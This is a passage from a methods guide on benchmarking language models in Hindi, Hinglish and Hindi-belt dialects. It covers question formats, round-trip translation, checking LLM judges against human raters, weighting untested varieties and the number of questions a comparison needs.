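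A low reversion rate isn't always desirable, because an English reply follows the instruction when a "25%" item is almost entirely English. A more useful measure would sort replies into English, Devanagari Hindi, romanised Hindi and mixed text, and compare each with the form of the question. For real services, evaluators should also ask users which form they want, because someone who types in Latin letters for convenience may prefer to read Devanagari.

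High reversion rates don't mean that current models can't write romanised Hindi. When Sharma, Meesala and colleagues asked the four models for it directly, only Qwen3.5-35B returned a word-for-word copy of the English for Hindi. Counting only exact copies would miss English replies that were worded differently, but models with a strong tendency to fall back on English would probably have produced more exact copies.

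### Which mixtures sound natural

Researchers often generate mixed text because they can't get enough real examples. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tried and failed to obtain natural Hinglish question-answering data, so it made its own by putting English words from a dictionary into Hindi sentences. This method starts from Hindi grammar, which usually provides the sentence structure in Hinglish. Indi-RomCoM starts from English instead, and its lowest level keeps English sentence structure.

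A sentence that mixes Hindi and English can be grammatical and still sound wrong. To say "they are dancing", a Hindi speaker can use the Hindi verb, *wo naach rahe hain*, or an English one with *karna* ("to do"), *wo dance kar rahe hain*. Choudhary and colleagues studied 30 such pairs of verbs. Fourteen native Hindi speakers fluent in English saw pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb and marked their preference on a seven-point scale.

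| Preference | Number of verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi verb | 13 | tear |
| English verb | 3 | kiss |
| No clear preference | 12 | change |
| Speakers divided | 2 | imagine |

The researchers compared these preferences with the probabilities that seven open models gave the same sentences. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

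Here N is the number of tokens in the sentence, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Dividing the perplexity of the Hindi version by that of the English-verb version gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means the model predicts the Hindi version better. For example, perplexities of 20 for *naach rahe hain* and 25 for *dance kar rahe hain* give a ratio of 0.8.

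Each verb appeared in five sentences and three spellings, and a majority of the 15 ratios determined the model's preference. None of the models matched the speakers significantly better than chance. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with the right category for 40% of the verbs. Labelling every verb "either will do" would have been right for 14 of the 30, or 47%. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the Hindi verb in 23 cases, while Sarvam-1, the only model trained largely on Indian languages, favoured the English verb in 20.

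Sarvam-1's probabilities did contain some useful information. Choudhary and colleagues used speakers' ratings to train a simple classifier on these probabilities, and it distinguished verbs with a strong Hindi preference from the rest with an F1 of 0.81. They describe this as an optimistic upper bound because they searched many combinations of inputs and had no separate data to test the best one.

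For test makers, this means that a model's probability estimates are a poor filter for generated Hinglish. The evidence is indirect, because the seven models were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, while Indi-RomCoM's text came from Claude. The study is also small, and speakers often disagreed with one another. Still, a program that swaps in English verbs by rule will produce some grammatical sentences that hardly anyone would say.

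A mixing index can't detect unnatural Hinglish sentences. Choudhary and colleagues cite earlier work in which such indices correlated poorly with how acceptable people found Hinglish sentences. Das and colleagues asked native speakers to rate naturalness, but they report only how far the raters agreed, not the ratings. This doesn't show that the sentences were natural, because raters can also agree that a sentence is unnatural. The agreement for Hindi, a kappa of 0.56, is an average of values that are almost all exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that there were very few ratings or that they varied very little.

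The safest source of test items is text that people wrote for their own purposes, used with their permission and without personal details. If a team has to generate items, it should show each one to several speakers, ask whether they would write it themselves, and let them rewrite it if not.

### Registers without a separate score

None of the fifteen audited benchmarks or the studies above separately scores official letters, court Hindi or casual rural speech, though smaller tests of these may exist. MILU includes law questions and the Samiksha benchmark covers legal advice, but neither shows whether a model can understand a court order or draft a letter to a district office.

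A test of official letters could give the model a few facts, such as a lost ration card and the date of the loss, and ask it to write an application to the right office. People who handle such applications could say whether they would accept it. The main difficulty in testing rural speech is finding contributors with little schooling, whom the Samiksha pilot hardly reached. Recruiting by district, as Vaani does, would bring in more varied speakers, and recording both the place and the situation would help separate casual speech from dialect.

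Court Hindi shows why "formal" is too broad a label for a test. Courts still use many Persian and Arabic words, such as *muqadmā* (case), *gavāh* (witness) and *zamānat* (bail). A translator or model asked for formal Hindi might replace these words with Sanskrit terms that a litigant has never heard. A test of court Hindi should therefore start from real court documents.

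## Choosing the question format and scoring the answers

After collecting material such as chat messages or court documents, a team has to choose a task for the model and a way to score its answers. The model can pick an option, give a short answer, write freely or translate. These tasks test different abilities, and the easiest ones to score tend to reveal the least about a model's Hindi.

### What each format shows

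Sitaram quotes a question from the Samiksha pilot: "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" Shivratri is a Hindu festival. A test maker could use this question in four ways:

| Format | Task | What success shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the likeliest effect of fasting with low blood pressure from four options | The model can read the question and recognise the answer | No writing in Hindi |
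| Short answer | Name one such effect | It can recall the answer and write a few words | Correct answers can differ in wording |
| Free writing | Answer the original question | It can give usable advice in Hindi | A poor answer may come from weak Hindi, weak medicine or ignorance of the festival |
| Translation | Put the question into Bhojpuri | It can understand one variety and write another | No test of medical or local knowledge |

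Multiple choice is popular because a program can mark it, but a model can gain points by guessing. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) mentions another weakness, selection bias, in which a model favours certain options whatever they contain. Running each question with the options in several orders shows how much this bias affects the score.

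Short answers remove the options but are harder to mark. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference. Word-level F1 works as it did for naming dialects, but it counts words: extra words in the answer lower precision, and missing ones lower recall. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of automatic marking, both measures may favour short answers. Suppose the reference is *chakkar ānā* ("dizziness"). A model that replies with just those words scores 1. A model that replies *vrat meṁ chakkar ānā ek lakṣaṇ hai* ("dizziness is one symptom during a fast") has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/7, because just two of its seven words are in the reference:

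F1 = 2 × (2/7) × 1 ÷ (2/7 + 1) ≈ 0.44

Both answers are right, so the difference in score reflects only their length.

### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation as a better test of language ability:

1. A model translates an English text into another language, then translates the result back into English.
2. A second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the two English texts and lists the errors. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.
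3. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of 100 points, so a single critical error is enough to fail it. The model's score is the share of texts that pass.

Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the model that scores the answers only has to read English. Both are advantages for languages with few translators.

In the full Lost in Translation benchmark, models translate each of 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. The benchmark has eight chains, including one that runs through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and then Punjabi. On that chain, Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.5% of the texts and Qwen3-30B passed 5%. Informal writing was the hardest, with an average pass rate of 31% across all models and chains.

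To check whether the scores match what users value, Skorobogat and colleagues compared them with ratings from LMArena, the voting website that began as Chatbot Arena. They used three open models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a "thinking" variant that reasons at length before answering and a variant that does not. For this comparison, the models translated the texts from English into one language (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Spanish) and back.

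| Test | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24, translated competition maths | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE, regional exam questions | −0.26 |

These are Spearman rank correlations:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With six models, swapping one neighbouring pair makes Σd² equal to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The round-trip test therefore ranked the models in the same order as the users did, except for one such swap. Of the 720 possible orders, only six agree at least this well with the users' ranking, so the p-value is 6/720, or 0.008.

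The other two tests correlated much more strongly with English tests of the same skills. The correlation was 0.94 between MT-AIME24 and English competition maths, and 0.83 between INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro, an English test of academic knowledge.

Skorobogat and colleagues then sorted the models' mistakes by hand. The thinking variant of Qwen3-235B failed maths problems in French, Russian and Thai always because of faulty reasoning. Over 96% of its INCLUDE errors in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in its knowledge. Across four models, factual mistakes made up 81% to 98% of the INCLUDE errors, depending on the language, and errors from misunderstanding a question were rare.

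This is good evidence that strong models fail these tests mainly for reasons other than poor reading. It is weaker evidence about small models. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, often missed INCLUDE-2.0 questions that it could answer in English. A factual error can also be partly a language problem, if the model would have recalled the right fact in English. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that most failures happen in English anyway, because models usually reason in English. But they report that Qwen3-235B, the model they examined most closely, reasoned in the language of the question throughout INCLUDE.

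The correlations need more caution because they come from only six variants of three models, in pairs that differ mainly in thinking. Thinking raised maths scores by more than 20 points but did little for user ratings, so this choice of models made a low correlation likely. Wu and colleagues studied 30 models that varied much more in general strength and found a correlation of 0.86 between translated school maths scores and Chinese users' votes. None of the seven languages in the comparison with user ratings is Indian, so nobody yet knows whether round-trip scores predict which model Hindi speakers prefer.

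Translating back into English can also hide faults that matter in Hindi. If a model translates a polite "you" as the intimate *tū*, the word still comes back as "you". Leaving half the nouns in English makes the translation back easier. Most seriously for dialects, a model asked for Bhojpuri could write standard Hindi and still recover the English perfectly.

Skorobogat and colleagues tested some of these worries with 60 extra texts containing idioms, ambiguous words and changes of register. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, and the stronger ones often carried an awkward phrase through to the end instead of repairing it. These results ease the worry about meaning, but they don't show that the intermediate translations were good Hindi. Anyone using the method for Hindi or a dialect should have speakers read a sample of those translations.

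### Giving local knowledge its own score

INCLUDE's weak link with user ratings is a reason not to treat its score as a measure of language ability, but local facts are still worth testing. Sitaram gives the example of a police officer who asks a chatbot for exercises to ease knee pain from long hours of standing. The reply recommends a Nordic track machine and wall-mounted bars, and better grammar would not improve this advice because few Indian police stations have that equipment.

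Fraud is another example. A model that writes excellent Hindi could still miss a scam and cost its user money. India has had a surge of scams involving one-time passwords and UPI, its instant payment system. Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026) describes a researcher at AI4Bharat considering whether models built in the West would recognise these scams and flag suspicious requests for details of Aadhaar, the national identity number.

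User ratings are also a poor check on local knowledge, because users who don't know a fact can't tell when an answer gets it wrong. Benchmark makers should therefore publish separate scores for language and local knowledge. Skorobogat and colleagues want future test suites to combine round trips with writing tasks that start in the local language and test cultural knowledge.

### Settings that change the score

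Two teams can give the same items to the same model and get different scores. An evaluation harness, software that sends items to many models under fixed settings, helps only if the team chooses and publishes those settings.

**Instructions and examples.** The instructions for a Hindi question can be in Hindi or English. Hindi is usually more realistic, and English instructions may encourage an English reply. Even without English instructions, models don't always answer in the language of the question. Qwen3-32B answered Swahili maths problems in Swahili only about half the time. The team should state the required reply language and record how often each model uses it. Every model should also be given the same worked examples, or none. In Indi-RomCoM, three examples raised Claude's scores by about six points.

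In a multiple-choice test, a program has to find the chosen option in the model's reply. If it searches only for the letter B, it will reject replies that give the Devanagari letter *kha*, the usual second label in a Hindi exam, or the text of the option. The program should accept all three forms. The team should count replies the program can't interpret separately from wrong answers and read some of them, since a high number may mean the program is faulty.

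**Spelling.** The word "Hindi" has two accepted Devanagari spellings, हिंदी and हिन्दी, which a program that compares characters treats as different. Numbers can appear as 12 or १२. The team can convert such variants to one form before marking, or list several accepted answers. Romanised Hindi needs a longer list or a human marker. In the speech tests in the first section, accepting any of three transcripts cut the average error rate by seven points. However, converting dialect spellings to standard Hindi would remove the differences that a dialect test should measure.

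**Reasoning effort.** Many models can answer at once or reason first. The results from Skorobogat and colleagues for the chain of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi show how large the effect can be:

| Model | Texts passed without thinking | Texts passed with thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0% | 88.5% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 46.5% | 45.5% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.0 |
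| Qwen3-235B | 48.0% | 55.0% | +7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 57.0% | 74.0% | +17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.0% | 48.0% | +27.0 |

With thinking off, DeepSeek passed more than twice as many texts as Qwen3.5-35B, but Qwen3.5-35B was slightly ahead with thinking on. A table that mixed the two modes could put almost any of the middle models on top.

Reasoning accounts for only part of the change. The two Qwen3-235B variants are separately trained models, and all the Qwen pairs also used different sampling settings, which control how random the word choice is. GLM-5 used the same sampling settings both times, so its 17-point gain is the clearest evidence of the effect of reasoning. The chain also doesn't show how much of the gain was in Hindi.

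Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that reasoning often hurts translation, especially of informal text, but their figures are more mixed. Across all eight chains, reasoning lowered the score for informal text in four pairs of variants and raised it in three, with a 13-point gain for GLM-5.

Length limits should be considered together with reasoning effort, because a model that reaches its token limit may not have given an answer yet. In the maths test, Kimi K2's thinking variant could use up to 131,072 tokens, while the other models could use up to 38,912.

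### Language models as judges

People grade free-text answers best, but they are slow and expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and a marking guide, and returns a score. It can also compare two answers and choose the better one.

The first large test of this method in Indian languages was *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of ten languages. Three Karya workers and GPT-4 then judged 21,690 pairs of answers, and scored another 2,880 answers for language, quality and invented facts. The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two raters.

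| Task | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| The same, cultural questions only | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring a single answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| The same, cultural questions only | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 was nearly as good as a person at choosing the better of two answers, but much worse at scoring answers one at a time. It often missed grammatical mistakes. When people found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It also ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people ranked it.

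Rankings were more reliable than individual verdicts because some of the errors cancelled out. For the 20 Hindi models, Kendall's τ between the human and GPT-4 rankings was 0.80 with paired answers and 0.67 with single scores. GPT-4 therefore reversed the human order for roughly 19 of the 190 possible pairs of models with paired answers, and roughly 31 with single scores.

Judges newer than GPT-4 have some of the same problems. In the Samiksha health pilot, Hamna and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Sarvam-M gave nearly every answer close to full marks. The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's scores.

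Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied this pattern with 42 judges, counting versions they had trained further. Their clearest results come from five judges, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, that scored 1,182 of the Pariksha answers. Three people had rated each answer, so the researchers could compare three kinds of agreement:

| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
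|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer do what the question asked? | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Does it contain invented facts? | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |

The quality of the language matters most for a Hindi test. On this measure, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed far less with people. The judges may all miss the same errors. If none of them notices a wrong verb ending, they will all give the sentence full marks, and their agreement will look like proof of quality.

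Averaging several judges' scores reduces random errors but not the errors the judges share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing the judges' scores, and those of a third person, with the mean of two other people's scores. On whether the language was acceptable, the correlation with that mean was about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges and 0.43 for the third person. They estimated that adding more similar judges would never close the gap. On whether the answer did what the question asked, two judges were enough to match a person.

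The health pilot's very low correlations are harder to interpret because it merged the ratings of its 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed. Some of the judges' apparent failure may be due to noise in the human scores. The 2026 study found no sign in that pilot that judges favoured answers from their own model family, whereas GPT-4 did so in Pariksha.

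Judges do much better with simple questions that have clear answers. Three checks in Hindi illustrate the range:

| What the judge decided | Answers checked | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse a harmful request? | 320 | 95.6% | 0.91 |
| Did it understand a romanised health message? | 20 | 95% | 0.64 |
| Did its reasoning on a maths problem get "lost in translation"? | 50 | 78% | 0.55 |

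The results on refusals come from *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), those on health messages from Khullar and colleagues, and those on maths from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025). The health result shows why percentage agreement is not enough on its own. A kappa of 0.64 with 95% agreement implies that chance alone would produce 86% agreement, because the models had understood nearly all the messages. The figures would fit one rater flagging two messages as misunderstood and the other flagging only one of those two. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge detects misunderstandings.

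A judge that works in one language or on one task may fail in another. In the refusal study, Telugu was the only language in which native speakers agreed clearly less with the judge. But in the Pariksha answers, Telugu had the smallest difference between judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people. For romanised messages, Khullar and colleagues found 95% agreement in Hindi but 75% in Nepali, though each figure is based on only 20 messages, so one verdict changes it by five points.

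Better instructions can help models judge answers more accurately. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write a checklist for each question and answer before judging. Its accuracy in choosing between two answers to reasoning problems rose from 60% to 75% in Bengali and from 67% to 76% in Telugu. They did not test Hindi. The model built its checklists from English translations, so this method might still miss faults of register or dialect. *DIWALI* (2025) found that two small models used as judges gave texts adapted for Indian readers higher marks for cultural relevance than five people did.

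### What researchers check in practice

The 2026 review of LLM judges searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers. It found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judging in the title or abstract. Only 49 of them also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work, and 33 of those used a model to evaluate outputs.

Of the 33 papers, 26 used a GPT model as a judge, and 15 relied on a single model family. Ten did not check the judge against human ratings or known correct labels. Others did so only where it was easiest. For example, one team built a judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English.

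There is very little evidence for the Hindi belt. Bhojpuri and Maithili each appear in one of the 33 papers, both on translation, and Awadhi and Magahi appear in none. The search would have missed papers that named a language or dialect without using a term such as "low-resource", so a few more may exist.

The review ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Its main questions are:

- **The judge:** Would a simpler measure work as well? What are the risks in the real application? Did the team use more than one judge?
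- **The languages:** Which languages did the judge mark, and how well-resourced are they? Did the team test the judge, and the underlying model's general ability, in each one? How certain are the results for each?
- **The people:** Did people grade at least a sample in every language? How did the team choose them, and what are their language skills and expertise? Did it allow for disagreement and cultural bias?

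The question about simpler measures is especially useful for dialects. The review recommends using chrF, which counts the character sequences that an answer shares with a reference, to catch text in the wrong variety. A team with matched Hindi and Bhojpuri references could score each answer against both. If an answer meant to be in Bhojpuri scores higher against the Hindi reference, the model has probably written Hindi, even if the judge gave it full marks.

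### A procedure for checking a judge

1. Divide the marking guide into questions with clear answers where possible. "Does the answer tell the patient to see a doctor?" is easier to mark consistently than "Is the answer helpful?"
2. Draw a random sample of answers in each variety, from both strong and weak models. Two hundred per variety is a reasonable start.
3. Have three speakers of that variety grade every answer independently, without seeing the model's name or the judge's score. Record who gave each grade.
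4. Run at least two judges from different developers, preferably ones whose own answers are not in the comparison.
5. For each variety and criterion, report the agreement between people, between judges and people, and between judges, along with the number of answers.
6. Use the judge for the remaining answers only where it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Elsewhere, simplify the question, give the judge examples that people have graded, or keep human markers.

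Separate reporting matters because an average can hide low agreement in one language. Suppose kappa between human raters is 0.60 in both Hindi and Bhojpuri, while kappa between the judge and the human raters is 0.58 in Hindi and 0.20 in Bhojpuri. The team could use the judge for Hindi but would need human raters for Bhojpuri, and the average of 0.39 would not show this difference.

The human grading in this check is affordable. Watts and colleagues paid 10 rupees per judgment, and each judgment took about five minutes. At those rates, three people grading 200 answers on one criterion would cost 6,000 rupees (about $70) and take 50 hours in total, excluding recruitment and training.

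## Comparing models when some varieties are untested

Even after a team has chosen its questions and checked its judges, it will usually have to choose a model without scores for some varieties. Developers publish results mainly for standard Hindi, and a dialect test from last year won't include models released this month.

The following example is invented. Half of the messages to a service are in standard Hindi, 30% are in Hinglish and 20% are in a dialect. The team has these scores, as percentages of right answers, for two models:

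| Variety | Share of messages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Hindi | 50% | 82 | 78 |
| Hinglish | 30% | 60 | 70 |
| Dialect | 20% | 45 | Untested |

On standard Hindi alone, A leads by 4 points. To reflect all the messages, the team can multiply each score s by that variety's share w and add the results:

weighted score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

For A, this is 0.5 × 82 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 68.

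### The range for a missing score

Nobody can calculate B's weighted score without a dialect result, but it must lie between two bounds. The lower bound assumes that B gets every dialect question wrong, and the upper bound that it gets every one right:

lower bound = sum of w × s over the tested varieties

upper bound = lower bound + 100 × combined share of the untested varieties

B's lower bound is 0.5 × 78 + 0.3 × 70 = 60, and its upper bound is 60 + 100 × 0.2 = 80. A's 68 falls between them, so either model could be better for this service. The dialect score at which B draws level is:

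(68 − 60) ÷ 0.2 = 40

B wins if it scores above 40 on the dialect. The team now has a specific question that a fairly small test could answer.

Reasonable assumptions can narrow the range. If each question in the dialect test has four answer options, guessing would score about 25, which raises the lower bound to 65. If B does no better in the dialect than in standard Hindi, the upper bound falls to 75.6. A's score is still inside the range.

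A's drop in score from standard Hindi to the dialect is weak evidence about B's, because such drops differ widely between models, as the tests of Vietnamese dialects showed. A scores 37 points lower in the dialect than in standard Hindi. The same drop would give B 41 in the dialect and 68.2 overall, almost a tie with A.

Researchers are also trying to predict missing scores from published ones. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a system must predict a model's score in a given language, or which of several models does best, without access to some of the papers that report multilingual results. Good predictions could help a team decide what to test first. A results table should label predicted scores, because they would be least reliable for a dialect unlike anything researchers have tested.

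### Averages over different tests

A leaderboard has to do something about B's empty cell, and the choice can reverse the result:

| Method | A | B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Hindi only | 82 | 78 | A leads by 4 |
| Plain mean of the available scores | 62.3 | 74 | B leads by 11.7 |
| Weighted mean of the two varieties with scores for both | 73.75 | 75 | B leads by 1.25 |
| Weighted score, with the missing result as zero | 68 | 60 | A leads by 8 |
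| Weighted score with bounds | 68 | 60 to 80 | Undecided |

The plain mean, or macro-average, is the most misleading here. B's large lead comes mainly from having no score on the dialect where A scored lowest. If A's developer also left that dialect out, A's mean would rise from 62.3 to 71 without any change in the model. A leaderboard that averages whatever scores exist therefore rewards developers for skipping difficult tests.

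Leaving out a missing score is also an unstated guess at its value. When the team calculates B's weighted mean from standard Hindi and Hinglish alone, it gets 75, the same total B would have if it also scored 75 in the dialect. It is more honest to report that B averages 75 on the varieties that make up 80% of messages.

Averaging the available scores is nevertheless common. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes a community benchmark that weights each task equally and ignores missing values. Averaging is less harmful there because the benchmark is meant to show where models do well or badly rather than to name a winner. The same method would be a poor way to choose between A and B.

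Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose a method for ranking systems when some have no score on a whole task. For each task, they consider every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. If X beat Y and nobody tested Z, Z could come first, second or third, so Z beats X in one of the three possible rankings and beats Y in two. They add up these proportions over all the tasks and rank the systems by the totals. They report that this is more robust than existing methods.

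In the invented example, A wins on standard Hindi, B wins on Hinglish, and each gets half a win for the dialect, so the method produces a tie. It doesn't use the size of each lead, which helps when tasks have incompatible scoring scales but loses information here. It also treats every rank as equally likely for an untested model. That would be too generous to B if its developer ran a dialect test, got a bad result and didn't publish it.

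### Choosing the weights

Weighting by messages treats every message as equally important, but there are good arguments for other weights. Dialect speakers who received poor answers in the past may have stopped writing, so the service's logs would understate how many people need the dialect. Only some users can switch to standard Hindi when a model misunderstands them. A wrong answer about chest pain also does more harm than one about opening hours.

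The table applies four sets of weights to the same scores:

| Weights for standard Hindi, Hinglish and dialect | A | B | Dialect score at which B draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20%: the service's messages | 68 | 60 to 80 | 40 |
| One third each | 62.3 | 49.3 to 82.7 | 39 |
| 20%, 20%, 60%: priority for dialect speakers | 55.4 | 29.6 to 89.6 | 43 |
| 80%, 10%, 10%: mostly official letters | 76.1 | 69.4 to 79.4 | 67 |

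If B scored 55 in the dialect, it would win with the first three sets of weights and lose with the fourth. A team that disagrees about weights can do this calculation before arguing, since the disagreement may not affect the choice of model. If it does, no statistical method can resolve the disagreement, because the team is deciding how much each group's needs should count.

A team could instead require a minimum score in every variety. A minimum of 50 would exclude A immediately, however well it did in standard Hindi, and the team would have to test B in the dialect before choosing it.

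Designers of public leaderboards make the same kind of choice for their readers. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) averages scores across several tasks and up to 200 languages, giving each language equal weight. This stops English and Chinese from dominating the result, but it also gives Hindi the same weight as a language with a few thousand speakers. Readers can switch to a ranking for a single language. Where a dataset exists in two scripts, the monitor uses only the more common one, so it would probably exclude a separate romanised version of a Hindi test.

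### How many questions a comparison needs

The known scores are also uncertain. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of about ±10 points (1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)). Pomerenke and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they used only ten questions for each combination of model, task and language. A score of 60% on a single task in Hindi therefore has a margin of about ±30 points.

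To compare two models tested on separate samples of questions, the team combines their standard errors:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If the Hinglish scores of 60 and 70 came from 100 questions per model, B's 10-point lead would have a margin of about ±13 points, so A might really be as good. For the 82 and 78 on standard Hindi, the margin has to shrink to 4 points before the gap is statistically significant:

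n = (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.78 × 0.22) × (1.96 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 770

Each model would need about 770 questions. Even then, a true gap of 4 points would produce a significant result only about half the time, because chance would often make the observed gap smaller. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 1,600 questions per model.

**Giving both models the same questions.** With separate samples, one model may simply get easier questions. Using the same questions for both removes this source of error. Suppose the results for every 100 questions are:

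| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 72 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 12 |

A still scores 82 and B scores 78. The models have the same result on 84 of the questions, so only the other 16 help to show which is better. If u is the share that only A gets right and v is the share that only B gets right, then:

standard error of the gap = √((u + v − (u − v)²) ÷ n)

With u = 0.10 and v = 0.06, the 4-point gap becomes significant at about 380 questions, roughly half as many as before. The size of this reduction depends on how far the same questions are difficult for both models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects some overlap even between unrelated models and describes the gain in precision as free. However, the comparison requires each model's result on every question, and developers often publish only totals.

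When a dialect test has few questions and a model's answers vary between attempts, a team can also ask each question several times and average the results. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller finds that four answers per question halve the variance, which would cut a margin of error of ±10 points to about ±7. Unlimited answers would cut it only to about ±6, because the questions are still a small sample.

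Scores on benchmarks that repeat each question in several versions, as Indi-RomCoM does, need a wider margin of error. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for an Anthropic model. When Miller allowed for the repetition, the standard error rose to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 items gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. An average score across seven dialect varieties needs the same correction if the test repeats the same sentences in each.

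These methods are decades old, but model scores still usually appear without a margin of error. The software package *evalci* (2026) calculates margins of error from a table of per-question results, which should make them easier to report.

For B, the first 100 dialect questions would be far more useful than another 1,000 in standard Hindi, which wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from the untested dialect at all. The 100 questions would measure the dialect score to within about 10 points. Since the dialect makes up 20% of the weighted score, that is 2 points either way in the total, so the range of uncertainty from the dialect would shrink from 20 points to 4.

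### How often the best model changes with the language

On INCLUDE-2.0, the collection of local exam questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across the 91 languages, 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, but it came first in 55 of them. Another model beat it in the other 36, though Romanou and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

The full rankings of models were much more stable. The average Spearman correlation between a language's ranking and the overall one was 0.86, and the median was 0.95. The winner can still change often, because swapping the top two models barely affects a rank correlation. With two dozen models, the swap lowers it from 1 to about 0.999.

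For English translations of the same questions, the median correlation was even higher, at 0.97, yet GPT-5.5, the overall winner, did not come first in 63 of the 91 languages. Its average was only 0.1 points above Gemini's, so small differences decided the winner in each language.

A buyer needs to know how much accuracy they would lose by choosing the overall winner. Six of the languages in which another model beat Gemini show how much this varies:

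| Language | Questions | Best model | Its score | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Loss in points | Correlation with overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 541 | GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 78.2% | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 2,765 | GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Azerbaijani | 6,143 | GPT-5.5 | 83.9% | 83.0% | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 642 | GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 42.7% | 4.4 | 0.63 |
| Tangale (Nigeria) | 273 | Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 25.3% | 8.8 | 0.17 |
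| Maithili | 245 | Gemma 3 12B | 47.1% | 37.1% | 9.9 | 0.38 |

The Kannada result depends on a lead of one test question. The paper describes its count of changed winners as filtered for sampling noise, but a lead that small is unlikely to have passed such a filter, so the eight significant cases are a better guide than the full count. In Turkish and Azerbaijani, choosing Gemini would lower the score by less than a point, which few users would notice.

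Low correlations can also mislead. In Oromo, an Ethiopian language, the ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.007 with the overall ranking. But the best model scored only 27% on questions with four options, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These results are a poor basis for choosing a model for Oromo, because none of the models could answer the questions reliably.

Maithili matters most for the Hindi belt. Gemma's lead over Gemini has a margin of error of about ±9 points if the scores are treated as separate samples, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the answer key still needs checking.

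The paper doesn't report which model did best in Hindi or how closely the Hindi ranking correlates with the overall ranking. Hindi is in neither the list of the ten languages that agree most with the overall ranking nor the list of the ten that agree least, so its correlation must be between 0.63 and 0.98. Kannada, Telugu, Gujarati and Malayalam are all among the ten highest. Standard Hindi has at least as much written text as these languages, so its correlation is probably near the upper end of that range.

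A buyer who needs a model for standard Hindi can use an overall ranking to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it by testing the models on Hindi questions. For Maithili or Bhojpuri, the shortlist should be longer, because a model from the middle of the overall ranking might do best.

Romanou and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. They measured how much more accurate models were on regional questions in the original language than in English translation. In Chinese, models were 3.6 points more accurate in the original language on questions from mainland China, but 1.2 points less accurate on those from Hong Kong. In Spanish, the original language gave a larger advantage than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia and a smaller one for Panama and Uruguay.

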